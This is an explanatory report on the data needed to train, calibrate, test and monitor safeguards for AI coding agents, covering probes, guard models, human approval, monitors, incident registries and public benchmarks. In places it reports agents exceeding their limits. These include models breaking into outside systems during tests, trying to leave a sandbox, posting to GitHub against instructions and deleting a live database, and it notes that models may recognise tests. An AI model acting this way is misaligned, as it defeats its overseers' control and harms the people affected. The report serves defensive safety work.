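# Data Sufficiency for Training, Testing and Enforcing AI Risk Controls

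## What is an AI risk control, and what data does it need?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. An AI risk control is a safeguard that prevents, blocks or detects one defined kind of failure by an agent. Examples include a filter that stops an agent from deleting shared files and a rule that a person must approve each payment.

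ISO 31000:2018, the international standard on risk management, defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reprints this definition along with the standard's warning that a control may not have the intended or assumed effect. *Controls for agentic systems*, a guide from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), says that a control for AI agents can limit the damage from a failure or make the failure less likely. GovTech also wants every control to be measurable, so that a team can easily check that it has implemented the control correctly.

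A team can check by inspection that a control is in place. To check that it works, the team needs examples of the failure, to see whether the control catches them, and examples of ordinary behaviour, to see whether it lets them through. Data sufficiency means having enough examples of both kinds.

### A coding agent with five controls

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its software. The agent reads files and web pages, edits code and runs commands. The company adds five controls:

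- A fixed list of permitted commands. Commands on the list run at once, and all others go to further checks.
- A prompt-injection detector. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. The detector here is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text).
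- An action classifier, which checks each proposed command before it runs. It is a guard model: a language model that developers have trained or instructed to judge whether content or an action is safe.
- A human approval step for actions with large consequences, such as changing a live database.
- A monitor that reviews finished runs. It reads the trajectory, the full record of one run with its instructions, actions and results. It comes too late to block anything, but it can prompt a repair.

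The AI developer Anthropic uses something similar in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of safe tools, an injection probe, an action classifier and a fallback to human approval.

### Four uses of data

For the action classifier, the company has collected 200 cases of a single failure, the deletion of shared files. Some come from real runs, and others are synthetic, meaning that someone wrote or generated them.

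The company can train the classifier on these cases to tell harmful deletions from harmless ones. The classifier then scores each new action, and the control blocks any action that scores above a threshold. To choose that threshold, the company needs a calibration set of labelled cases kept apart from the training and test cases. The company then uses the test cases to measure how often the finished control makes errors. After launch, it still has to sample live actions to check whether the error rates hold.

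The EU AI Act divides development data in a similar way. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to tune its other settings (such as a threshold), and testing data for an "independent evaluation" before release. The Act's *Article 10* requires all three for high-risk systems that involve training a model on data.

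The company cannot use the same 200 cases for all of these jobs. A classifier can score well on its own training examples by matching details that will never recur, such as the name of a folder. Setting the threshold creates the same problem. If the company puts the threshold just below the lowest score among its failure cases, the control is guaranteed to catch all of them, so that result is almost no evidence of how it will do on the next deletion.

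Test cases also become less useful over time, because each time engineers study the misses and repair the control, the test cases become training material. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one way to address this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that its action classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also reports that the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the unseen attacks with those its engineers had worked on, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement.

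Live records cannot replace a test set on their own, because the control affects what gets recorded. It logs the commands it blocks, but a command it misses is recorded as a miss only if somebody notices the damage. However, a fixed test set cannot show that attackers have changed their methods. GovTech lists this as a common source of residual risk, since guardrails trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. Cases from live use can be added to the next round of training or the next test once people have labelled them, but the same case cannot be used for both.

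So the company has to divide its 200 cases. If 100 go to training and 40 to setting the threshold, 60 remain for the test, and those 60 limit how precisely the company can estimate the control's error rate.

### What each type of control needs

Some controls skip one or two of these uses. None can skip testing.

| Type of control | To build it | To set the blocking point | To test it | To watch it in use |
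|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (list of permitted commands) | No examples; engineers write the rule | None; a command is on the list or it is not | Safe and harmful commands, including harmful uses of permitted ones | Harm from permitted commands; safe commands held up |
| Probe (injection detector) | Labelled failure and benign cases, with the model's activations for each | Scores on separate labelled cases | New cases, including attack styles absent from training | Labelled samples; fresh data for every stage when the underlying model changes |
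| Trained guard model | Often thousands of labelled examples | Scores on separate labelled cases | New labelled cases | Labelled samples of both blocked and allowed actions |
| Instructed guard model | A written policy; no examples for that policy | Cases for adjusting the wording and any cut-off score | New labelled cases for each policy | Labelled samples; a new test after each change of policy |
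| Human approval | Instructions and practice for reviewers | A rule for which actions need approval | Dangerous requests planted among routine ones | Approval rates; harm found after approval |
| Later review | Depends on whether a rule, a model or a person reviews | Labelled trajectories, to decide which runs to flag | Complete trajectories with and without known failures | A random sample of runs that raised no flag |

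Even a fixed rule needs test data. Many people would put the standard Linux file-search command on a list of harmless tools, but it has an option that deletes every file it finds. Only a test case that uses this option exposes the gap in a rule that allows the command. Open-source projects write such cases. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent whose tests check that blocked websites stay blocked and that login text inside a web address does not get around the block.

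Instructed guard models remove the need for training examples on each new policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a developer's written policy and the content to classify as input. OpenAI recommends them where developers lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk, which it says traditionally takes thousands of hand-picked examples. However, OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models.

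The policy text alone also doesn't show how well such a model will apply it. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of cases correctly under a strict measure that fails a case if the model gets any one of several policies wrong. On an older set of moderation examples, it scored 82.9% on F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. Both tests used text, so neither establishes how well the model would judge an agent's commands.

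Human approval needs test cases for the same reason, though teams seem more likely to forget this. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code. Even so, a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands is a very weak control, and nobody could have learned that just from knowing an approval step existed. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so a test that plants its dangerous request in the first few minutes would overestimate how often reviewers refuse.

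Anthropic also used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The model graded only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. This kind of later review can compare groups of flagged sessions, but it cannot count failures that were never flagged, so the table lists a random sample of unflagged sessions among the data needed.

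Controls are much more common than tests of them. Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of the 148 in which a model's commands could change the host computer, 92.6% had some form of approval or authorisation control. Across all 157, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had tests related to security or safety, but only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. These figures cover only public code, so they omit private tests, and some of the tests they include may be poor.

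### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A failure case is an example of the behaviour that a control should catch. A benign case is an example that it should let through. Suppose the company tests its action classifier on 50 failure cases and 1,000 benign ones:

| | Control blocks | Control allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cases | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign cases | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of failure cases that the control lets through, which here is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign cases that it blocks, which here is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The two rates need separate data. Another 10,000 benign cases would give the company a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate but would not improve its estimate of the miss rate.

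Overall accuracy is misleading because it mixes the two. The classifier is right in 1,025 of 1,050 cases, or 97.6%. A control that allowed everything would catch no failures but still be right in 1,000 cases, or 95.2%.

The base rate is how often the failure occurs among all actions or runs in real use. The test cannot measure it because the company chose how many failure cases to include. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a harmful deletion. Of the 100 harmful deletions in a million actions, the control stops 90 and misses 10. It also blocks 2% of the 999,900 benign actions, producing 19,998 false alarms. Only about one block in 223 stops a harmful deletion, even though the control's error rates are the same as in the test.

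### One system, many controls

A company needs this evidence for every control it relies on, and there can be many. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which identifies risks from an agent's components and capabilities and attaches controls to each risk. The framework's public *Interactive Risk Register*, from GovTech, lists 46 risks and 88 controls. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a catalogue entry for the December 2025 version, gives a higher figure of 108 controls because it counts a control once for each risk it addresses.

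No single agent needs all 88 controls. In one example, Khoo and colleagues take a research agent with 38 applicable risks, score each risk for impact and likelihood, and keep 10 risks with 17 associated controls. For a coding agent that can run code and change system settings, they keep 25 risks. Some controls don't require failure cases. For example, a legal agreement that stops a model provider from logging data requires a lawyer instead. But seven of the 88 controls are guardrails against particular kinds of content or attack, from prompt injection to copyright infringement, and failure cases collected for one of these can seldom be used to test another.

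Users of the register have to do this testing themselves. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, and LatticeFlow's catalogue, which has a place for concrete tests linked to each control, lists none for the framework. The likelihood scores are also judgements on a five-point scale, which is a sensible way to rank risks but does not provide a base rate. For the risk that the coding agent deletes files or database tables, Khoo and colleagues choose 4 out of 5, citing a published incident with another coding tool.

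Some of the controls are also too general to test as written. "Require human approval before executing high-impact actions" doesn't specify which actions are high-impact. GovTech's *For governance teams* shows how an organisation might make this control more specific, for instance by requiring a manager's approval for transactions above $1,000 or for changes to more than 100 records. A tester can then write cases just above and just below each limit.

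With many controls in one system, it is tempting to report a single score, and a single score can hide a control that hardly anyone has tested. Suppose the company runs 2,000 failure cases against its five controls, each case against the control that should catch it:

| Control | Failure cases | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted commands | 1,200 | 1,200 | 100% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 700 | 686 | 98% |
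| Human approval | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Monitor of finished runs | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| Action classifier | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All controls | 2,000 | 1,962 | 98.1% |

The overall score of 98.1% mostly reflects the command list and the injection detector, for which test cases are easy to write. The action classifier had only four cases, so its results could move the total only between 98.0% and 98.2%. Even if it had caught all four, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Reporting each control and each kind of failure separately, with its own number of cases, avoids this problem. Anthropic does this when it lists 52 real overreaching actions separately from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

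## What records of AI agent failures exist, and what is missing?

A company with only four failure cases for its action classifier can look for more in its own logs and in published sources, which are mostly incident catalogues and ready-made test sets. Both have too few cases, for several reasons, and the company needs to know which reason applies before it pays for a remedy.

### Five kinds of shortage

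- The failure has not happened. When a company first lets its agent change the payroll, there is no run in which the agent paid the wrong people. Until there is one, the company has to write or generate its cases.
- The failure happened, but nobody noticed. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* reports that Anthropic discovered the breaches in a review it carried out after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
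- Somebody noticed the failure, but nobody labelled it. A developer sees that the agent has deleted a shared folder, restores the folder from a backup and carries on. The log contains the deletion, but nothing separates it from the many deletions that users asked for.
- Somebody labelled the failure but did not share it. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, present 440 harmful tasks for agents and keep 132 of them private, so that the tasks cannot leak into a model's training data. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep cases to themselves.
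- Nobody had defined the failure. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, extends a list of failure types that the laboratory had drawn up for general tool-using agents. The old list had no precise entry for an agent that wrecks the code repository it is working in, so the laboratory added one, "destructive workspace mutation".

A remedy for one kind of shortage can be useless for another. Better logging cannot record a failure that has not happened, and a law that makes companies share labelled cases does not get the remaining cases labelled. Failures that have not happened are especially hard to distinguish from failures that nobody noticed, because neither appears in a company's file of known failures.

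### What a count of zero means

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from the monitor it uses to check its employees' coding agents. Across tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor raised about a thousand alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest models, and it read all of an agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. People reviewed the more severe alerts within 30 minutes.

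This is a large body of evidence, and few companies could match it. However, the zero is a count of alerts, and the number of failures behind it depends on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the monitor misses each of the most severe failures with probability *m*, independently of the others. If *T* such failures occurred, the chance that the monitor missed all of them is *m* multiplied by itself *T* times, or *m*<sup>*T*</sup>. The table gives the largest number of failures for which that chance is still at least 5%:

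| Monitor's miss rate | Most failures compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 99% | 298 |

This calculation doesn't use the number of trajectories. That number matters only for converting the count into a rate, and 28 failures in 20 million runs would still be a very low rate. The figures are therefore good evidence that severe failures of a kind the monitor can recognise were rare. They provide no evidence about kinds it cannot recognise at all, because it would raise no alerts however many of those failures occurred.

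OpenAI's only check on the miss rate was a comparison with employee reports. The monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. This is limited evidence, because employees report only the failures they happen to see, and these may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could also share their blind spots, which is one reason OpenAI has older models read the trajectories too. Measuring the miss rate properly would require planting failures, including some designed to escape the monitor.

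Records can also have gaps because some runs are not monitored. OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. If traffic is counted in runs, up to 10,000 in every ten million were unmonitored. These runs came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so they were not a random sample, and unusual failures seem likely to occur in unusual set-ups.

Pre-release test records might also miss a failure because the model behaved differently during the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they used to, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

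### Failures that no test had anticipated

A few months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a case of the fifth shortage. OpenAI had run its usual evaluations on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, then given a limited group of employees monitored access. The model took unwanted actions of a kind that those evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

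In one incident, employees told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did that instead. The model also often kept trying when it met a technical restriction, whereas earlier models had given up.

OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. A test set of single commands cannot include such a failure. The coding company's action classifier checks one command at a time, so it could score perfectly on that test set and still miss the failure. The company's monitor of finished runs might catch it, but testing the monitor requires complete trajectories, which are slower to collect and label.

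OpenAI used the incidents to write new adversarial evaluations, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

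The new evaluations are a real gain, because OpenAI found that improvement on them correlated with safer behaviour in actual use. The replay is weaker evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many the safeguards caught, and the model did not always repeat the same action when it met the same situation again. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay did not test them on unseen cases. The finding of "no serious circumvention" is another count of zero from a monitor with no published miss rate.

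OpenAI describes a few of the incidents but does not release the new tests, so other organisations cannot reuse those tests either. The failures, which were previously undefined, are now labelled, but the fourth shortage still applies to them.

New kinds of agent will probably keep producing failures that have not yet been defined. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds a category when an agent introduces a risk that the old list cannot express, such as bypassing an approval step. It refines a category when the old idea still applies but needs more detail. For a coding agent, "failure to validate tool outputs" now covers test results and build logs. However, there is no agreed list to extend. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), says that researchers often have no consensus on how to characterise the failures of single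 agents or estimate how often they occur.

### From raw episode to test case

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The sources expected the total to grow. The public record was far smaller. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 actions by two models during cybersecurity tests in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

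The September total of tens of thousands of episodes does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's March count of a thousand moderate alerts and no severe ones, because the two counts differ in scope. The March count covered only OpenAI's internal coding agents. The September total covers at least two companies, mixes tests with real use, and includes failed attempts. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

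The total also depends on how many tests the companies run. Mills cites a test in which Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model a task that it could not solve from inside its sandbox, a closed test environment. The model tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs of this one test would produce 3,000 episodes, all with much the same cause.

A reviewer has to establish several facts about an episode before it can become a test case. For example, a log entry may show that an agent deleted a folder. If the user asked for the deletion, the case is benign. If the folder was shared and the user had asked only for a tidy-up, it is a failure case for the action classifier. If the instruction was planted in a web page, it is also a failure case for the injection detector. The reviewer therefore needs the user's request, the agent's permissions and the state of the files at the time, and must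 also mark the step at which the control should have acted. The company then has to merge duplicates and remove private data. If it has not kept the surrounding trajectory, it can't do most of this and can't use the episode as a test case.

Finding safety-relevant behaviour in agent records takes a lot of work. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes a test set for duties that a coding agent leaves unfulfilled. The researchers ran agents on standard software tasks and kept 5,684 valid trajectories, but most contained no behaviour relevant to safety. They had to filter the runs, have a model annotate those that remained, and have people review the annotations. Relevant behaviour is probably at least as sparse in real agent logs, because serious failures are rare in ordinary work.

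Labellers also disagree. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that four AI models judged 500 synthetic agent trajectories as safe or unsafe for an early version of the ATBench dataset, and disagreed on 227 of them (45%). Two researchers then independently reviewed each disputed trajectory, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

The exact type of failure is harder still to label. The later version of *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 trajectories. Five reviewers audited all of them and changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but they corrected 165 finer labels on 129 unsafe trajectories. In a separate check, three people each labelled 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the official label for the source of the risk 84.7% of the time, but the label for the type of failure only 67.3%.

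That last figure matters for risk controls because a control targets one type of failure. If people file a third of the cases under some other type, a tester cannot be sure which cases the control should catch, and some of the control's apparent misses will be disagreements about the label. A company can reduce the problem by writing a narrow definition, such as "deletes a file that other users can open, without a request to do so", and labelling only the cases that fit it.

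### What reaches the public

The most detailed public catalogue of agent failures is probably the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 2026:

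| How the event became public | Records | Caused real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records (285) are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which show what could go wrong but seldom document harm. The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to the coding company, which is worried about accidental deletions. In one of them, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes. But the 92 failures cover every kind of system in the registry, including physical machines, so only some involve a coding agent.

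The registry cannot supply a miss rate or a base rate. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not report how any control performed. Controls rarely make the news when they work, so even complete records would overstate how often they fail. The counts also have no denominator, because nobody knows how many agent runs took place without an incident. Kumar and colleagues state these limits and recommend the registry for finding gaps in tests. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

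They use it that way on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Every case involves an attacker, so a control could pass them all without being tested on the kind of failure that destroyed the Replit database. A company can make the same comparison with its own test set, without needing failure rates.

Reporting laws could reveal more cases, but the current ones have large gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines rules in US states and the European Union. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

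GovAI makes seven recommendations, which would address different shortages. Mandatory reports of near misses would add cases, and including incidents from training, testing and internal use would cover the settings where developers found many of the 2026 failures. Rules on what data developers must preserve would help with labelling. GovAI also recommends independent investigations, more reliable ways to trace an action to an agent, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early, and follow-up to ensure that developers fix faults and share what they learned.

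I think the preservation rule would help testing most, because a short incident report without the trajectory gives a tester little more than an idea for a synthetic case.

Product teams face the same lack of evidence at a smaller scale. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for each. The teams had many controls, including human oversight, limits on actions and restricted access, but no reliable way to assess whether they worked. One developer said that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains everything else. An event like that could become a valuable test case if the team kept and labelled a record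 of the run. The interviews come from a single company, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Public test sets

Researchers have built several public sets of labelled trajectories. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives the counts for six that it uses to test probes and guard models. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds two variants of ATBench, one for OpenClaw, an agent that works across many applications, and one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

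| Test set | Trajectories | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 1,215 | 1,078 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 1,080 | 1,170 |
| AgentDojo (newly collected runs) | 2,075 | 369 | 1,706 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 534 | 764 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 497 | 503 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 301 | 270 |
| ATBench-Claw | 500 | 296 | 204 |
| ATBench-Codex | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Li and colleagues count 564 cases in R-Judge, seven fewer than in the table, so a test report should state which version it used. The unsafe shares, mostly around half, are not base rates.

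The AgentDojo row shows why a set of attacks differs from a set of failures. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases but no labelled trajectories. *Agent Safety From Within* therefore ran agents on it, and they carried out the attacker's task in only 369 of 2,075 runs. A more careful agent would have produced fewer failures from the same attacks. The labels also suit some controls better than others. If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the run is labelled safe, but an injection detector should still raise an alarm.

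Other sets consist of tasks or scenarios for an agent to attempt. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) presents OS-Blind, which tests whether agents that operate a computer cause harm while following harmless-looking instructions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests both agents and the guardrails around them. The next table shows how many cases such sets have in each category, with ATBench's unsafe trajectories for comparison:

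| Test set | Cases | Categories | Cases per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 440 harmful tasks | 11 types of harm | 40, from 10 base tasks |
| OS-Blind | 300 tasks | 12 types of harm | 25 on average; 64 for credential phishing, 12 for harassment |
| GuardianAgentBench | 580 scenarios | 6 domains | About 97 on average |
| ATBench | 497 unsafe trajectories | 14 types of failure | About 36 on average |

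A dataset with hundreds of cases can have only a few dozen relevant to any one control. In AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al.), the 40 tasks in each category are 10 tasks in four versions each, some with less detail and some with a hint about which tool to use first. The benchmark also includes a benign counterpart for each harmful task, so testers can measure false alarms.

Dividing the records into finer categories leaves fewer cases in each. ATBench labels each unsafe trajectory with one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 types of failure and one of 10 types of harm, which allows 1,120 combinations. It has 497 unsafe trajectories, so at least 623 combinations have no cases. Splitting the set for training and testing reduces the numbers further. *Agent Safety From Within* holds back 200 ATBench trajectories for testing. If about half of them are unsafe, the test set has an average of roughly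 seven unsafe trajectories for each type of failure.

ATBench-Codex is probably the closest match for the company's deletion classifier, because it covers coding agents and has a category for destructive changes to a workspace. Only some of its 250 unsafe trajectories will involve deletion, though, and none will show the company's own folders and permissions. The company could use the trajectories to find obvious weaknesses before launch, but would still have to collect and label deletions from its own agent.

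## How many examples does it take to train a control?

The coding company set aside 100 of its 200 deletion cases to train its action classifier. To find out whether 100 is enough, it can draw a learning curve. It trains the classifier on 25, 50 and then all 100 failure cases, with an equal number of benign cases each time, and measures each version's error on the same held-out cases. If the error is still falling at 100, more cases would probably help. If it has levelled off, more cases of the same kind won't help much, and the company should look for different cases or a different classifier.

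With so few cases, one version can beat another by luck, so the company should repeat the exercise with several random draws. It also can't see what happens beyond 100 examples, where the best guide is research on much larger datasets.

### How the error of a probe falls

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). For each model they used ten training sets, ranging from 32 to a million labelled examples.

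Error here is 1 minus AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case. Suppose a probe gives two failure cases scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two benign cases scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The failure case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 and the error is 0.25. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 0. This error is calculated without setting a threshold, so it is not a miss rate, and a probe with a low error can still miss many failures at the very low false alarm rates that many controls need.

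Publicly available safety datasets were too easy for this work. On 14 of them, Wu and Wei trained a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in an example, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With just 32 labels, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of these datasets. That is weak evidence that the probe can detect harm, since it may only have learned the vocabulary. The coding company would have the same problem if all its failure cases mentioned a "shared folder" and none of its benign cases did.

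Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of matched pairs, in which the two examples differ only in the part that decides the label. The truth task, for example, pairs "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false version that says "United States Marine Corps". The sycophancy task is to spot an assistant agreeing with a false claim, and the policy task is to decide whether content violates a given clause. The other three tasks cover harmful requests that appear on their own, inside a jailbreak (text written to make a model comply), or inside data that an agent reads.

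For the seven models in the Qwen2.5 family on the truth task, the error roughly followed this formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where E(N) = 0.15 × N<sup>−0.22</sup> and B = 3,400.

N is the size of the model in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labelled examples of both kinds. B is a constant fitted to the measurements. E(N) is the floor, the error that the probe approaches as D grows. B / (B + D√N) is the share of the gap between the error from guessing and the floor that remains after training on D examples.

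For a model with 7 billion parameters, the calculation goes like this:

1. The floor is 0.15 × 7<sup>−0.22</sup>, or about 0.098.
2. The distance from guessing to the floor is 0.5 − 0.098, or 0.402.
3. The probe has covered half of that distance when D√N equals B. This happens at 3,400 / √7, or about 1,300 labels, where the error is 0.30.
4. At 10,000 labels, the remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 26,458), or 0.114. The error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114, or about 0.14.

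| Labels | Predicted error, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels lowers the error by 0.18. The next 90,000 labels lower it by 0.04, and the 900,000 after that by less than 0.01.

The formula is too optimistic for this model. It predicts an error of 0.15 at about 8,600 labels, but the probe actually needed about 16,000, and its error never quite reached 0.10. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the typical gap between predicted and measured error was 0.03, and the largest was 0.115. A team can use the formula to estimate whether it needs hundreds of labels or tens of thousands, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

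### Why more labels stop helping

More labels help a probe find the pattern in the activations that best separates failure cases from benign ones, but they do not change the activations. If the model represents a true statement and a false one in much the same way, the probe cannot tell them apart, however many labels it is trained on.

The measurements fit this explanation. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest, a fall of about 14% for each doubling in size. Wu and Wei also replaced the linear probe with small neural networks that read the same activations, but on average this made no real difference. Training the underlying model for longer did help. With a million labels, the error on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage.

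Larger models also need fewer labels to get near their floor. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway there, and the largest needed 240.

### How much the task matters

Wu and Wei found the same general pattern in all six tasks, but the number of labels varied enormously. These are the numbers that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed to reach four levels of error:

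| Task | Error 0.20 | Error 0.15 | Error 0.10 | Error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 330 | 920 | 19,000 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 | Not reached |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 | Not reached |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 | Not reached |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | 61,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Truth | 6,200 | 16,000 | Not reached | Not reached |

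The coding company's 100 failure cases and 100 matching benign cases give it 200 labels. That would be enough to get the error below 0.20 on harmful requests, but not on any other task in the table. Nobody has measured how many labels are needed for deletions of shared files, so the company would have to find out from its own learning curve.

On prompt injection, the error falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The fitted value of B is only 111, compared with 3,400 for truth, so the formula predicts that the 7-billion-parameter model will reach an error of 0.10 with fewer than 500 labels, but it needed 8,200. When the curve is nearly flat, a slightly wrong estimate of the error can put the predicted number of labels far off. Wu and Wei show that adding a constant for the curve's steepness cuts the typical gap on this task from 0.045 to 0.015.

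In the prompt-injection task, both examples in each pair contain a planted instruction, and the probe has to decide whether that instruction is harmful. The company's injection detector has to notice whether an instruction was planted at all, so the figures in the table may be a poor guide to how many labels such a detector needs.

Error on the policy task falls slowly with more labels and larger models. Even the largest Qwen2.5 model needed 88,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10. One likely reason is that the labels are noisy, since they come from a mix of human votes, category lists and AI judges. If some labels in the test set are wrong, even a perfect probe will appear to make errors.

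### Planning for a model that nobody has probed yet

A company that changes its agent's underlying model must retrain its probes. Wu and Wei tested whether results from smaller models could predict how well a probe would work on the next larger one. At the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. Predictions for the whole learning curve were less accurate, with 47% within 0.02. The method requires at least three smaller models from the same family, because the constants differ between families. At 8 billion parameters, for example, the half-way point on the truth task is about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5.

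The formula can also help a team choose between collecting more labels and using a larger model. It picked the cheaper option in 33 of 45 cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule of moving to a larger model once the curve flattened. But Wu and Wei counted only computing costs. If a reviewer has to reconstruct each failure from logs, labels are expensive, so the larger model will be the better choice more often.

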